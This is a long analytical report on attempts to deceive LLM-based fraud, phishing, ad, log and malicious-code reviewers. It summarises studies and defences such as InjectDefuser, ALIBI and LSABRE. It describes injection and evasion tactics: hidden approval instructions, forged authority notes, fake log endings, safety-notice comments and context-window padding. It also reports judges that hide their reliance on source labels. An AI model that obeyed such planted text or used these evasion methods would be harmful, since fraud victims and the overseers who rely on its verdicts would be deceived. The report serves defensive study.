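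At least one scammer has tried this against automated advertising review. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes an advertisement found in December 2025 for "military" glasses, with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page contained 24 hidden attempts to make an AI reviewer approve the advertisement. Some were false assurances that a compliance team had already checked it, and others were injected instructions to approve it.

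The scammer hid the text in many ways, including invisible elements, several languages, and a script that assembled the message only after the page had loaded. Labels in the code identified the methods. A scammer who doesn't know how the reviewer works has reason to use many methods at once, because only one has to succeed.

Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had succeeded against a deployed ad checker. The heading above the case calls it the first real-world "bypass", which readers could mistake for a report of success, but the evidence supports only an attempt.

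Similar attempts seem to be getting more common, though most have other targets. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Google found 32% more malicious hidden instructions on the public web in February 2026 than in November 2025. These instructions usually targeted AI agents, and their aims included stealing data, deleting files and manipulating search results. Neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Koide and colleagues searched real phishing sites for injections aimed at LLM detectors and found no clear examples.

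### Commands with and without authority

A suspect can also get text to a model through security logs. When someone tries to break into a website, the site records the request, including fields that the attacker filled in, such as a username. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) added four kinds of text to these fields in 120 malicious log entries they had generated. GPT-4o mini then classified each entry, summarised it or recommended a response. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded when the prompt included no defence.

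| Added text | Entry called harmless | Summary hid or played down the attack | No action recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain command to disregard earlier instructions | 0% | 7% | 9% |
| Forged authority, such as an administrator's approval | 68% | 49% | 34% |
| Forged formatting, such as a false end to the log followed by a verdict | 17% | 96% | 39% |
| Command disguised as encoded data | 0% | 0% | 0% |

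The plain command and the forged approval were meant to produce the same verdict, but only the forged approval worked. It differed by claiming that someone with authority had already decided. As the spam tests also suggested, training a model to resist injected commands doesn't necessarily protect it from other misleading text, in this case a false statement about who approved something. Some small models still obey commands, as Gemma 7B did in the bot tests.

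Summaries were the most vulnerable output. With forged formatting, the model almost never labeled entries "benign", yet 96% of its summaries left out the attack, played it down or suggested that no action was needed. A monitoring system that looked only for false "benign" labels would have missed nearly all of these failures. Summaries of entries with the encoded command never failed, so the model could describe the attacks when nothing misled it.

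The study tested one small model from 2024 on synthetic log entries, so the differences between the rows are more informative than the exact rates.

### Why claims of authority work

Models learn from text in which experts and verified sources are usually right, and many products then rely on them to trust search results and other retrieved documents. Deference to authority is useful in those settings, but it is a weakness when anyone can claim to be an expert or a verified source.

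Early tests found small effects. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, added a persuasive sentence to each of a set of incorrect solutions to maths problems and had 14 models grade them. For four of the models across six sets of problems, a claim that an expert had checked the work raised the average score in 18 of 24 comparisons. Appeals to consistency with the grader's past decisions raised average scores more often and by larger amounts, but by at most 8%.

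In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) asked eight models trivia questions, then repeated the questions with a note that attributed a wrong answer to a verified source. All of the models except Gemini 3.1 Pro abandoned 45 to 88% of their correct answers. Most of the models were less affected when the user claimed to be an expert and gave the same wrong answer.

To find out whether these are the same weakness, Kumar and Chopra looked inside the open models. At each step, a model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers averaged these lists over prompts with the source note and over prompts without it. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, is a direction v that represents the note's effect. They then removed that direction:

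```
h' = h − α (h · v) v
```

Here h · v measures how far h points along v, and α sets how much of that part to remove. With α = 1, h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), the result is (0, 4).

In Qwen3.5, removing the source direction lowered agreement with wrong sources by 69.6 percentage points and agreement with wrong users by 16.8. Removing the user direction lowered agreement with wrong sources by 10.8 points and agreement with wrong users by 41.6. Two other models gave similar results. Training a model not to flatter its users may therefore leave it just as likely to accept a "verified" note. Judging fraud differs greatly from answering trivia, however, because a fraud model usually has other evidence about the case.

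Models can be misled even when they can check the evidence themselves. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, studied four models that judged whether AI agents had completed their tasks. The judges could run code and inspect files or databases. A false note that an expert had already reviewed the work overturned up to 40% of their correct verdicts. In about 70% of these reversals, the two Claude models had investigated and reached the right conclusion, then changed it to agree with the supposed expert.

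A note that stated a conclusion as fact swayed the judge more than an instruction to check for a particular fault. Confident wording and a more credible source increased the effect. This matches the success of false assurances against phishing detectors, although the instruction in this experiment did not specify a verdict.

The 40% figure is a poor estimate of the effect a fraudster's text would have, for two reasons. First, the note was in the system prompt, where the operator puts its own instructions and a suspect can't normally write. Notes inserted among the material under review had roughly half the effect. Second, on four of the five datasets it was easier to make a judge condemn good work than approve bad work, and a suspect needs approval.

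Clearer source labels may not solve this problem, because models don't always use them. In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same statement in the same position and changed only whether its source was trusted. The agents' next action differed in 5.4% of cases where the statement competed with other evidence, and in 1.7% where it supported that evidence. When the action stayed the same, the agents may have followed the statement from both sources or ignored it from both.

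When a claimed source does affect a model's judgment, the model may not say so. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that LLM judges preferred answers labelled as an expert's to those labelled as an ordinary person's, and ranked answers labelled as an LLM's or of unknown origin lower still. Their written reasons almost never mentioned the labels. GPT-5 was open about relying on the "research site" message, which may be more disclosure than an analyst can usually expect.

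### Payments

Most tests with payments use agents that carry out requests, so they are weak evidence of how a model judges suspicious records. In *FinVault*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked ten models doing simulated financial jobs. In the payment tasks, attack success rates ranged from 6.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 41.1% for two Qwen models. Against GPT-5 Mini, pretending to be an authority worked better than ordering the agent to override its instructions (29.9% versus 25.2%), but against Qwen3-Max it worked much worse (43.9% versus 64.5%).

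A system that both judges and makes payments may correctly identify a fraudulent request and still pay it. *Beyond Belief* (2026) examines this problem with 196 false notices about payments, passwords and other practical matters, each paired with a legitimate one. It cites earlier work in which agents recognised a risk and acted harmfully anyway. A bank would therefore need to test both how suspicious its system rates a payment and what the system then does with it.

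None of these experiments tested misleading text in the description line of a transfer, where a customer might call a payment a family loan. The tests with web addresses suggest that a few words can be enough to mislead a model, and the description line has room for a short assurance. But a bank's model would also receive amounts and account histories.

### Insurance claims and refunds on current models

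The best evidence on models from late 2026 comes from claims that a customer can't prove. For *The Follow-Up Effect*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote 130 requests for refunds, insurance payments, bank services and university decisions. Each failed the written rules because one item was missing, such as a receipt. The model received the rules, a verified fact sheet and a note that the prompt clearly labelled as the customer's unverified words, and had to approve or deny the request.

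Pleading, arguing and insulting the reviewer raised wrong approvals by at most 3.1 percentage points. Inventing a fact that the request was missing, such as claiming to have attached the receipt, raised them far more. The increase was even larger when the customer sent the false claim after the model had denied the request.

| Model | Reasoning | Invented fact in a new request | Same words after a denial |
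|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Off | 39.2% | 85.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | On | 0.0% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | Off | 19.6% | 36.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Off | 8.6% | 44.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | On | 3.0% | 22.4% |
| Seed-2.0-Mini | Off | 36.2% | 80.3% |
| Seed-2.0-Mini | On | 46.7% | 95.3% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | On | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In one case, Claude Haiku 5.5 denied a claim for a broken stand mixer because there was no receipt. The customer replied that a copy was attached, though it wasn't, and the model approved the claim on the grounds that the customer had supplied one. When a new request included the same words, the model denied it and called the receipt unverified.

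A model may treat a later message as an update to the fact sheet. Yao and colleagues tested this by adding a line stating that someone had rechecked the records after the customer's latest message and found no change. With that line, approvals after a denial fell from 36.6% to zero for GPT-5.6-Luna and from 85.4% to 7.1% for DeepSeek without reasoning. But the line also reduced approvals of new requests, so timing can't be the only explanation. Seed with reasoning still approved 74.8%.

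Forged authority had much less effect here than in the security logs. A note from a supposed supervisor who had already approved the request significantly increased wrong approvals only for Seed with reasoning, which approved 42.1% of those requests. Seed approved only 3.6% without reasoning, so more reasoning doesn't reliably protect a model. The models are newer than GPT-4o mini, and their prompt labelled the note as unverified. Either difference could explain why they did better than the model in the security logs.

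Models also make errors when nobody lies to them. On *InsClaimBench* (2026), a test with 3,780 insurance cases, six models were only 70 to 76% accurate at the hardest step, which concerned the event and its cause.

GPT-6.1-Sol approved none of the 130 requests under any tactic, and none of the follow-ups. This is the most encouraging result in this area because it means a current model can treat a plausible, specific claim as unproven. The model had an advantage, though, because Yao and colleagues had used it as one of two models to confirm that each request deserved a denial, and had dropped any request where it disagreed. They also ran it only once per request in each condition, so they could have missed a low error rate. For follow-ups after a denial, the data are compatible with an error rate of up to 2.7%.

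## Harmless text added in bulk

Padding means adding harmless text around suspicious content without changing that content. For example, the owner of tidyhome_84 could leave every paid review as it is and post 190 ordinary ones around them. Unlike a false assurance, the added text doesn't have to mention honesty.

Every model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can take at once, so if padding makes the text too long, a system may cut off the suspicious part before the model receives it. A larger context window helps only with this problem. Even when the model receives the suspicious part, padding can make the model overlook it, or notice it but decide that the whole looks harmless.

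Spammers used padding long before LLMs. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) describes the "good word attack", in which a fairly small number of well-chosen innocent words got spam past older filters. Many of those filters in effect added up points for individual words. If an email's scam phrases add 5 points to its spam score and each word typical of honest mail subtracts half a point, ten such words bring the score back to zero. LLMs don't add up fixed points for each word, so the attack may not work as well on them.

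### Hidden text in scam emails

Padding in an email can put off the victim, so scammers often hide it. *Measuring Modern Phishing Tactics* (Dalmiere, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) examined 386 phishing emails that users had reported to a French organisation in 2024. In 59 of them (15.3%), the sender had hidden meaningful harmless text, such as news articles and Wikipedia passages. The hidden text had no clear effect on the scores from SpamAssassin, a conventional spam filter, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out a change in either direction.

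Two more recent emails seem to target AI filters. Bertiger and Wescott, who work for the email security company Sublime Security, describe a fake cloud storage renewal notice that contained text from a real Adidas newsletter in font size zero. The other email posed as a health insurance announcement and contained a scene from a romance novel in letters almost the same colour as the background. Bertiger and Wescott call this indirect prompt injection, but "padding" is more accurate because neither hidden passage contains instructions for the model.

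Sublime's product caught both emails. It flagged the storage scam because of its brand impersonation, urgent language, suspicious links and unfamiliar sender. The newsletter text removed none of these signals. Bertiger and Wescott think such text could change a verdict when the other signals are weak, but they don't report how often that happens. Sublime also has an obvious reason to publish examples its product caught. The emails show that scammers are trying padding, but they provide very little evidence of how well it works.

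### Safety notices in 100 malicious scripts

Cloudflare, a company whose customers run small programs on its network, has published a much larger test. In March 2026 its researchers found a script with thousands of lines of comments, which a computer ignores when it runs the code. The comments falsely assured AI reviewers, in several languages, that the code was harmless, and they also made the script longer.

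Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) tested seven unnamed models on 100 scripts that the company had confirmed as malicious or abusive. About half the scripts were for phishing and a third for relaying internet traffic. The researchers inserted 1 to 1,000 similar notices at random points in each script and asked the models for a verdict, making 18,400 calls in all. "Frontier" models are the flagship ones, and the others are faster and cheaper. The table shows the share of scripts that each model flagged.

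| Model | No notices | 20 notices | 1,000 notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier 1 | 67% | 67% | 76% |
| Frontier 2 | 61% | 64% | 68% |
| Frontier 3 | 62% | 67% | 75% |
| Non-frontier 1 | 90% | 67% | 72% |
| Non-frontier 2 | 65% | 75% | 91% |
| Non-frontier 3 | 72% | 67% | 68% |
| Non-frontier 4 | 59% | 65% | 72% |

Twenty notices seriously reduced the catch rate of only one model, non-frontier 1, from 90% to 67%. The average for the other six rose slightly, from 64% to 67.5%, and reached 75% with 1,000 notices. Cloudflare says this is because so much repetition looks suspicious in itself.

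The test included no harmless scripts, so it could not measure the false alarm rate. Non-frontier 2 may have become better at recognising abuse, or it may have flagged almost anything with a thousand notices in it. That would be a reasonable rule, since few honest developers would write a thousand notices, though legitimate software may well contain one or two. At the highest volumes, two of the frontier models also gave some garbled answers or refusals.

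The effect of the notices' language varied by model. With 1,000 notices, switching from English to Russian raised non-frontier 3's catch rate from 68% to 82%. Non-frontier 2 flagged scripts most often when the notices were in English, while frontier 1 flagged 76% with English notices and 83% with each of the other four languages. Estonian notices lowered the catch rate for five of the seven models, by 3 to 6 points. Cloudflare also reports that frontier 2 was biased against Chinese and Arabic, but at this volume its rates were 69% and 67%, compared with 68% for English, and differences that small could easily be chance.

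### The "1% bypass zone"

Cloudflare concludes that notices work best when they make up less than 1% of a file. Its evidence is this table, which pools the English results from all the models:

| Share of the file taken up by notices | Results | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 789 | 67.3% |
| Under 1% | 2,528 | 53.3% |
| 1–10% | 822 | 77.0% |
| 25–50% | 283 | 97.9% |
| Over 50% | 439 | 98.9% |

The trouble is that notices fill less than 1% of a file mainly when the file is long. Suppose 20 notices take up 4 KB. They would make up about 7% of a file that started at 50 KB, but only 0.1% of one that started at 4 MB. And the models missed long files far more often even without any notices:

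| File size | Scripts | Flagged, no notices | Flagged, one notice | Flagged, 20 notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94.1% | 93.7% | 99.0% |
| 100–500 KB | 18 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 500 KB–1 MB | 3 | 70.8% | 65.2% | 63.6% |
| 1–3 MB | 10 | 70.0% | 69.6% | 72.5% |
| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6% | 13.6% | 12.3% |

Without notices, the models flagged about 91% of the scripts up to 3 MB and 17.6% of the longer ones. A third of the scripts were longer than 3 MB. If they supplied just over half of the results in the "under 1%" row, the catch rate there would be 53.3% even if the notices had no effect at all:

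```
0.486 × 91.0% + 0.514 × 17.6% = 53.3%
```

Cloudflare doesn't publish the mix of file sizes in that row, but the longest scripts could plausibly account for just over half of the results. The totals imply eight runs of each version of each script, although the report lists only seven models. Five versions of the 33 longest scripts would produce 33 × 8 × 5 = 1,320 of the 2,528 results, or 52%. File length also helps explain the results at the other end of the table. A short file needs fewer notices to fill a quarter of it, and the models caught nearly all of the short files anyway.

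Comparing files of similar size is fairer. In files over 3 MB, 20 notices lowered the catch rate by about 5 points, much less than the 14 points in Cloudflare's comparison. In files under 100 KB, they raised it by 5 points. Since the models flagged at least 99% of the scripts under 500 KB with 20 notices, almost all of non-frontier 1's large drop must have come from longer files. That model may therefore really be vulnerable to a few notices in a long file, but the tables don't show a zone in which notices work on models in general.

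### Long files: unread or overlooked

File length affected the catch rate much more than the notices did, but the published tables don't show why. The models' context windows held between 376 KB and 2.8 MB, so files over 3 MB were too long for all of them. Cloudflare shortened 47 scripts to make them fit, and 46 scripts were over 500 KB, so the long scripts and the shortened ones must be almost the same group. A low catch rate in that group could mean that the models overlooked the malicious code or that they never received it. Cloudflare reports that models also missed malicious code that fit in the context window and was surrounded by harmless library code, but gives no separate figures for those cases.

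Non-frontier 1 makes the results harder to explain. It had the smallest window, yet without notices it missed only 10 of the 100 scripts, so it must have caught at least 23 of the 33 longest. That is about half of all the catches among the longest scripts across eight runs. Either the shortened scripts still contained enough evidence for a model to flag them, or this model flags long, dense code too readily. Testing harmless scripts of the same length would have shown which explanation is right.

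The researchers also did not lengthen any scripts to see what changed. Long scripts may contain different kinds of abuse from short ones, and developers routinely bundle large libraries with their own code for convenience. A controlled test would put the same malicious lines into files of different lengths and check that those lines were still in the file the model received.

*CASHEWS* (Noirot Ferrand, Adei and colleagues, 2026) tested LLM scanners on 512 large files from software packages, 166 of them malicious, and separately counted the files that went unread. Depending on the model and method, the scanners could process only 69% to 86% of the files, and they missed 28% to 40% of the malicious ones if unread files are counted as passed.

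The researchers then decoded disguised code, removed irrelevant parts and, if a file was still too long, sent only the three pieces most likely to be malicious. The scanners could then process at least 98.8% of the files and missed 16% to 22% of the malicious ones. With GPT-5.6-Luna and a single prompt, the number missed fell from 58 to 32. The shorter input probably explains much of that drop, although decoding also made some of the code easier to understand. The scanners still missed some malicious files because the malicious piece wasn't among the three sent.

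Attackers can also fill a model's context window with the malicious code itself. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and disguising a one-line program increased it from 6 tokens to 790. In June 2026, attackers compromised a package with more than 100,000 weekly downloads and encoded their code as a list of over 1.3 million numbers. The resulting 4.5 MB file was too long for many models. A scanner that skips long files would miss this code, just as it would miss malicious code padded with harmless text.

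### Details lost in long inputs

Reviews take up much less space than code. Meng and colleagues found that Amazon reviews average 30 words, so 200 reviews would come to about 6,000 words, or roughly 8,000 tokens, which fits easily in any leading model's context window. The bigger risk is that the model overlooks or discounts some of the text it receives.

The experiment closest to the review account is in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (Ghorbanpour and Fraser, 2025). It gave three small models numbered lists of 20 to 200 sentences and asked which were hateful, offensive or toxic. When harmless sentences were added to a fixed number of harmful ones, the models found fewer of the harmful sentences and made more mistakes in identifying them. They still estimated the number of harmful sentences fairly well. They did better on openly harmful sentences than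 on those that only implied something harmful, and usually did best when the harmful sentences were at the beginning of the list.

Judging each sentence separately avoids the dilution but can produce many false positives. Llama 3 8B caught 98% of toxic comments this way, and the published figures imply that it also flagged about 30% of the harmless ones.

Added text can also lower a model's accuracy even when the model finds the evidence. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted unrelated essays between the facts of a problem and the question. With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite the facts word for word for 970 of 1,000 problems, but its accuracy on those problems fell by 24.2%. Accuracy also fell when the researchers used blank spaces instead of essays. Larger models were mostly less affected.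 GPT-4o lost at most 8.5 points with blank spaces, and Gemini 2.0 did better on maths problems with the spaces than without them.

If 190 ordinary reviews lower an account's suspicion score, the cause may be their harmless content or just their length. This complicates any test of whether padding outweighs evidence. Scoring the same account with an equal amount of blank space in place of those reviews would help separate the two.

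Newer models have the same weakness, though it often appears at greater input lengths. Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *General Decision Models*, tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a commercial model that returns a decision instead of written text. All three became less accurate as the input grew, and made the least use of evidence in the middle of a text. On one collection of questions, Jev's accuracy was 93.5% for inputs of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and 74.5% for inputs of around 20,000, although the longer questions may also have been harder in other ways.

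The kind of padding may matter more than the amount. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, Jain and Velingker (2026) had models search about 26,000 random words for five consecutive words in alphabetical order. They then added eight near-matches, each with two words swapped, and either scattered them through the list or put them close to the right answer.

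| Model | Correct, no near-matches | Correct, scattered | Correct, close together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 97% | 1% | 98% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62% | 0% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 2% | 64% |

Eight near-matches were enough to ruin the search, but only when they were scattered throughout the list. Many failures occurred because the models reached the limit on answer length, and GPT-5.4 improved when the limit was higher. Scattered near-matches also did far less harm in word lists from real documents, where Opus fell from 61% to 49% and GPT-5.4 stayed at 36%. A word puzzle is very different from fraud detection, but the result suggests that enthusiastic reviews of other kitchen products would hide a paid review better than a chapter of a novel would.

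A fraud model often has to judge many items and then combine the results, which is harder than finding one fact. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tests this skill, and even leading models struggled with inputs of moderate length. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) reports that leading models have since come close to the maximum score on an older test that is mostly about finding facts, but not on Oolong. *SagaScale* (2026), which tested models on questions about whole novels, found that most became less accurate as the books got longer, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did not.

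### Two revealing reviews among two hundred

Suppose tidyhome_84 now has 200 reviews, and in two of them the owner mentions that the seller refunded the price after the review appeared. If the site sends the model only the latest 50 reviews, the owner can hide both from the model by posting 50 more. If the site sends all 200, a leading model will probably find two open admissions in 8,000 tokens. A small model is more likely to overlook them, especially if they come late in the list. Even Ghorbanpour and Fraser's most diluted lists were about 5% harmful, compared with 1% here.

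The task becomes much harder if the two reviews are suspicious only when read together. For example, the owner says in one review that a pan is the only one the family has ever used, and in the other says the same about a different pan. Such a contradiction could be in any of the 19,900 pairs that 200 reviews form.

The model may also find both reviews and treat them as exceptions. Some systems discount them simply by averaging. Suppose a system scores each review separately and gives the two revealing ones 0.9 and all the others 0.1. With ten reviews, the account's average is 0.26. With 200, it is 0.108, barely above the score of an ordinary review.

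Using the highest score instead of the average would keep the account at 0.9, but would be unfair to honest customers who write many reviews. If the system wrongly flags 3% of honest reviews and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one review in 26% of honest accounts with ten reviews and in 99.8% of those with 200.

Ordinary reviews can be evidence of honesty. A customer who has bought and reviewed 198 products over several years is probably not a full-time paid reviewer, and a model that takes this into account isn't necessarily misled. But 190 reviews that the owner generated in an afternoon are very weak evidence, and the text alone may not show how the reviews were produced. The two refunds matter however many honest reviews surround them. The site will therefore get a more useful answer by asking whether the account has posted any paid reviews than whether it looks genuine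 overall.

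## Changing how the model reads untrusted text

A site can protect a model without collecting new evidence by asking it a better question, cleaning the text, marking which parts the suspect wrote, checking the form of the answer, or training the model. These changes can stop a model from following a command or accepting an assurance in the text, but they can't restore evidence that a fraudster has removed from it.

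### Cleaning the text first

A reviewer can delete the comments in a program without changing what the program does. Cloudflare recommends deleting them as a "highly effective" defence against false safety notices, though it published no test of this. Deletion removes any assurance, command or padding in the comments but leaves misleading text elsewhere.

Deleting notices can also destroy evidence. One model in Cloudflare's test caught far more malicious scripts when they contained 1,000 notices than when they contained none, so a system should record that notices were present before deleting them.

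Honest comments can help a model too. Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026), in *ALIBI*, studied LLMs that look for security flaws in code when a dishonest contributor has added comments claiming that the code is safe. They decided against deleting all comments because earlier work had found that comments improve detection. They compared four other defences:

- An instruction told the model to treat all comments as untrusted.
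- A longer instruction told it to reach a verdict from the code alone, then change that verdict only if it found a real mistake.
- A separate call judged the code without its comments, and the main model received that analysis.
- A second LLM removed every comment that the visible code couldn't confirm.

The two instructions gave little protection and sometimes made the attacks more successful. The separate call helped substantially where it suited the system's design, but removing unconfirmed comments worked best on all four systems. A comment probably influences the analysis once it is in the prompt, even if the model is told to ignore it. The test was harder than most because the attacker could revise a comment after reading the model's explanation.

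Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agrees Too Much*, found something similar with the descriptions that contributors attach to code changes. Repeatedly revised descriptions got 32 of 33 known security flaws past two widely used review tools. When the researchers removed the descriptions, the tools detected the flaws again in every affected case.

Both results come from code, where a system can separate what a program does from what its author says about it. This separation isn't possible with reviews. A shopping site could delete the promise of honesty from tidyhome_84's profile, but it can't delete the ten reviews, because the model has to judge them. Deletion also can't help against rewriting or semantic camouflage, which leave no separate assurance to remove.

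A system can remove some misleading text from a web page by stripping out comments, metadata and elements that the browser never displays. But honest pages also contain hidden text, such as menus that open on a click. A phisher can also move an assurance that the page is legitimate into faint small print or into the web address, which the detector needs.

Cloudflare also suggests replacing the names programmers give to parts of their code with neutral ones such as "variable1". Alexopoulos and colleagues cite earlier work in which differences in names, comments and formatting changed LLMs' scores for code that worked the same way. The only benefit of neutral names is that a harmless-sounding name can't influence the verdict. Replacing names on accounts and web pages could do harm, because it would remove evidence of fraud such as a name that imitates a bank's.

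The most useful way to prepare text against padding is to select the relevant parts. When a file is too long, Cloudflare advises keeping the functional code and cutting standard libraries. Selection helped the package scanners in the CASHEWS tests, but it fails if it leaves out the malicious part.

### InjectDefuser

Koide and colleagues built a defence called InjectDefuser for their phishing detectors. It leaves the web page as it is and has three parts:

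- The prompt puts the page between markers that contain a random identifier, which a phisher can't predict and so can't easily imitate. It tells the model to ignore any commands inside, along with excuses such as research or training. It also splits the web address into its components, which makes a false domain easier to notice.
- The system looks for a brand name in the page's title and description, finds the brand's genuine domains in a database, and adds them to the prompt.
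- Software checks the form of the answer, repairs small errors and treats serious ones as possible signs of manipulation.

The next table compares InjectDefuser with whichever of the two ordinary prompts, simple or detailed, did better on that test. In each cell, the arrow runs from the ordinary prompt's result to InjectDefuser's.

| Measure | GPT-5 | Grok 4 Fast | Llama 4 Maverick | Gemma 3 27B |
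|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, 2,000 test pages | 10.1% → 0.3% | 65.1% → 26.1% | 75.6% → 61.7% | 55.4% → 36.7% |
| Attack success, message in web address only | 1.0% → 0.0% | 2.0% → 8.0% | 16.0% → 7.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| Attack success, real phishing pages | 20.9% → 8.9% | 43.6% → 25.8% | 62.2% → 48.0% | 45.3% → 20.4% |
| False alarms, ordinary websites | 0.8% → 1.2% | 5.2% → 4.4% | 1.2% → 3.6% | 6.5% → 25.2% |

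Only five of the 2,000 attacks succeeded against GPT-5, and false alarms hardly changed. Most attacks still worked against Llama 4. Gemma 3 seems to have improved partly by flagging more sites overall, including a quarter of ordinary websites, and it still failed on more than a third of the attacked test pages. When the message was in the web address, Grok did worse than it had with the detailed prompt.

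The 0.3% figure is probably too optimistic for everyday use. InjectDefuser's instructions list research, education and demonstrations as excuses the model should ignore, and the test used only those kinds of false assurance. A phisher who used a different excuse might succeed more often. The test pages also imitated ten famous brands, which are the easiest to find in a database. On the real phishing pages, 20 of 225 attacks on GPT-5 succeeded.

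Koide and colleagues didn't test the three parts separately, so the list of genuine domains, which is evidence from outside the page, may have helped more than the instructions. If a page imitated a small bank that wasn't in the database, the model wouldn't have that evidence.

InjectDefuser adds little time or expense. Checking a website with GPT-5 took 14.65 seconds on average, including 3.08 seconds for InjectDefuser's own processing. The longer prompt added at least 573 tokens, or about $0.0007 per site.

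### When the answer is malformed

Checking the form of an answer protects against text meant to make the model refuse, ramble or reply in the wrong format, but it can't catch a well-formed answer that is wrong. The attack success rates in the table above count malformed answers as successes, so a system that sent those answers to a person would have lower rates.

Scam Shield, a message detector built by Chang and colleagues, requires an LLM to answer "yes" or "no". If the answer contains neither word, four simple classifiers vote instead. This always produces a verdict, but the system doesn't check whether the message itself caused the strange answer. A malformed answer may be a sign of manipulation but doesn't prove it, because GPT-5's provider also refused thousands of ordinary scam messages.

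Orenstein and Birman tried a stricter check in their bot tests, giving the model an extra task with a known answer, such as repeating a fixed phrase. If the phrase is missing, an injected instruction may have displaced the original ones. With this check, Llama 3 8B was 97% to 98% accurate against injections meant to cause a refusal or endless output. This was higher than its 91% accuracy on unaltered accounts, probably because only the bots' text contained injections, so detecting an injection also identified a bot.

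With this check, Llama caught only 41% of the bots whose injections targeted the verdict itself. A model can repeat the check's phrase correctly and still follow an injected instruction to call the account human. The check was useless with Gemma and Mistral because they flagged more than 96% of genuine users.

### Warning the model about manipulation

A prompt can also warn the model that someone may have altered the text. Orenstein and Birman tested three warnings against plain rewriting. One was a bare warning, one included examples of altered text, and one listed signs such as a formal tone and repeated phrasing. The table averages the results over tweets that three models had rewritten.

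| Prompt | Llama, bots caught | Llama, false alarms | Gemma, bots caught | Gemma, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 77.0% | 15.0% | 34.0% | 6.4% |
| Bare warning | 95.1% | 36.5% | 42.4% | 16.2% |
| Warning with examples | 92.8% | 24.1% | 22.5% | 6.4% |
| Warning with a list of signs | 91.6% | 21.3% | 18.4% | 6.0% |

The list of signs worked best of the three for Llama, raising its accuracy from 81% to 85%, while the bare warning lowered it to 79%. All three made Gemma less accurate. The false alarms would be a serious problem on a real platform, where bots are much rarer than in this test. Among 10,000 accounts, 100 of them bots, the bare warning would help Llama catch 18 more bots, but Llama would also flag about 2,100 more genuine users.

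Research on code suggests why warnings help so little. Alexopoulos and colleagues gave models files with known security flaws and repaired versions of those files. With a neutral prompt, Claude 3.5 Haiku flagged 68.4% of both groups. When the prompt said that a specific kind of flaw was present, it flagged 83.4% of the flawed files and 82.0% of the repaired ones, so it flagged more files but was hardly any better at telling the two groups apart. The test was difficult because the repairs were often only a few lines long and some repaired files may have had other flaws.

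*Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites a study of eight models, which also found that several kinds of context, including earlier verdicts and the author's name, mainly changed how willing a model was to flag code. If a model already gives a score, a site can get much the same effect by lowering the threshold, and can choose exactly how far. Llama's results with examples and signs were somewhat better than that, because its catch rate rose more than its false alarm rate.

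The wording of the warning mattered even more against prompt injection. The list of signs raised Llama's average accuracy from 49% to 80%, but the bare warning lowered it to 39% and the examples lowered it to 25%. In one condition with the bare warning, Llama flagged 99% of the genuine users and only 9% of the bots. This result is almost exactly backwards, which may be partly due to how the software interpreted the answers.

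### Combining several models in LSABRE

No single prompt worked for every model and attack, so Orenstein and Birman combined several in a system called LSABRE. Several pairings of a model with a prompt check the account's text for tampering and vote. If they find tampering, LSABRE adds defensive instructions before the text reaches the bot detector, D:

```
verdict = D(text with defensive instructions)   if the vote finds tampering
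verdict = D(text)                               otherwise
```

A false alarm in the vote only changes the prompt for the final decision and doesn't label the account a bot. The vote is meant to exploit differences between the models. Given a list of signs of tampering, Mistral recognised 96% of the accounts it had rewritten but only 36% of those Llama had rewritten. Llama did well on both when asked a plain question about tampering. Mistral also classified a third of the unaltered accounts as rewritten.

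LSABRE was 86.2% accurate, catching 85.5% of the bots with a false alarm rate of 13.0%. The paper compares this with 72.5% accuracy for undefended models under attack, which is the average for Llama and Gemma over the rewriting attacks. Gemma lowers that average, as Llama alone averaged 84.6% on the same attacks.

The paper doesn't specify which attacks LSABRE's 86.2% covers. If it covers only rewriting, LSABRE did barely better than Llama alone. If it also covers injections, which hurt Llama much more than rewriting did, LSABRE was a major improvement. The researchers chose its members by how well they had done against these attacks, so the ensemble may do worse against new ones.

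### Highlighting signs of fraud

Instead of warning about manipulation in general, a system can mark the passages that look like fraud. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *FraudShield*, divide fraud tactics into four kinds: time pressure, suspicious details such as odd web addresses, requests for sensitive data, and claims of credibility. An LLM lists key phrases for each tactic, with a reason and a score from 0 to 10. FraudShield then groups overlapping phrases and averages their scores:

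```
tactic(K) = the tactic t with the highest average score s(K, t), if s(K, t) ≥ 5
```

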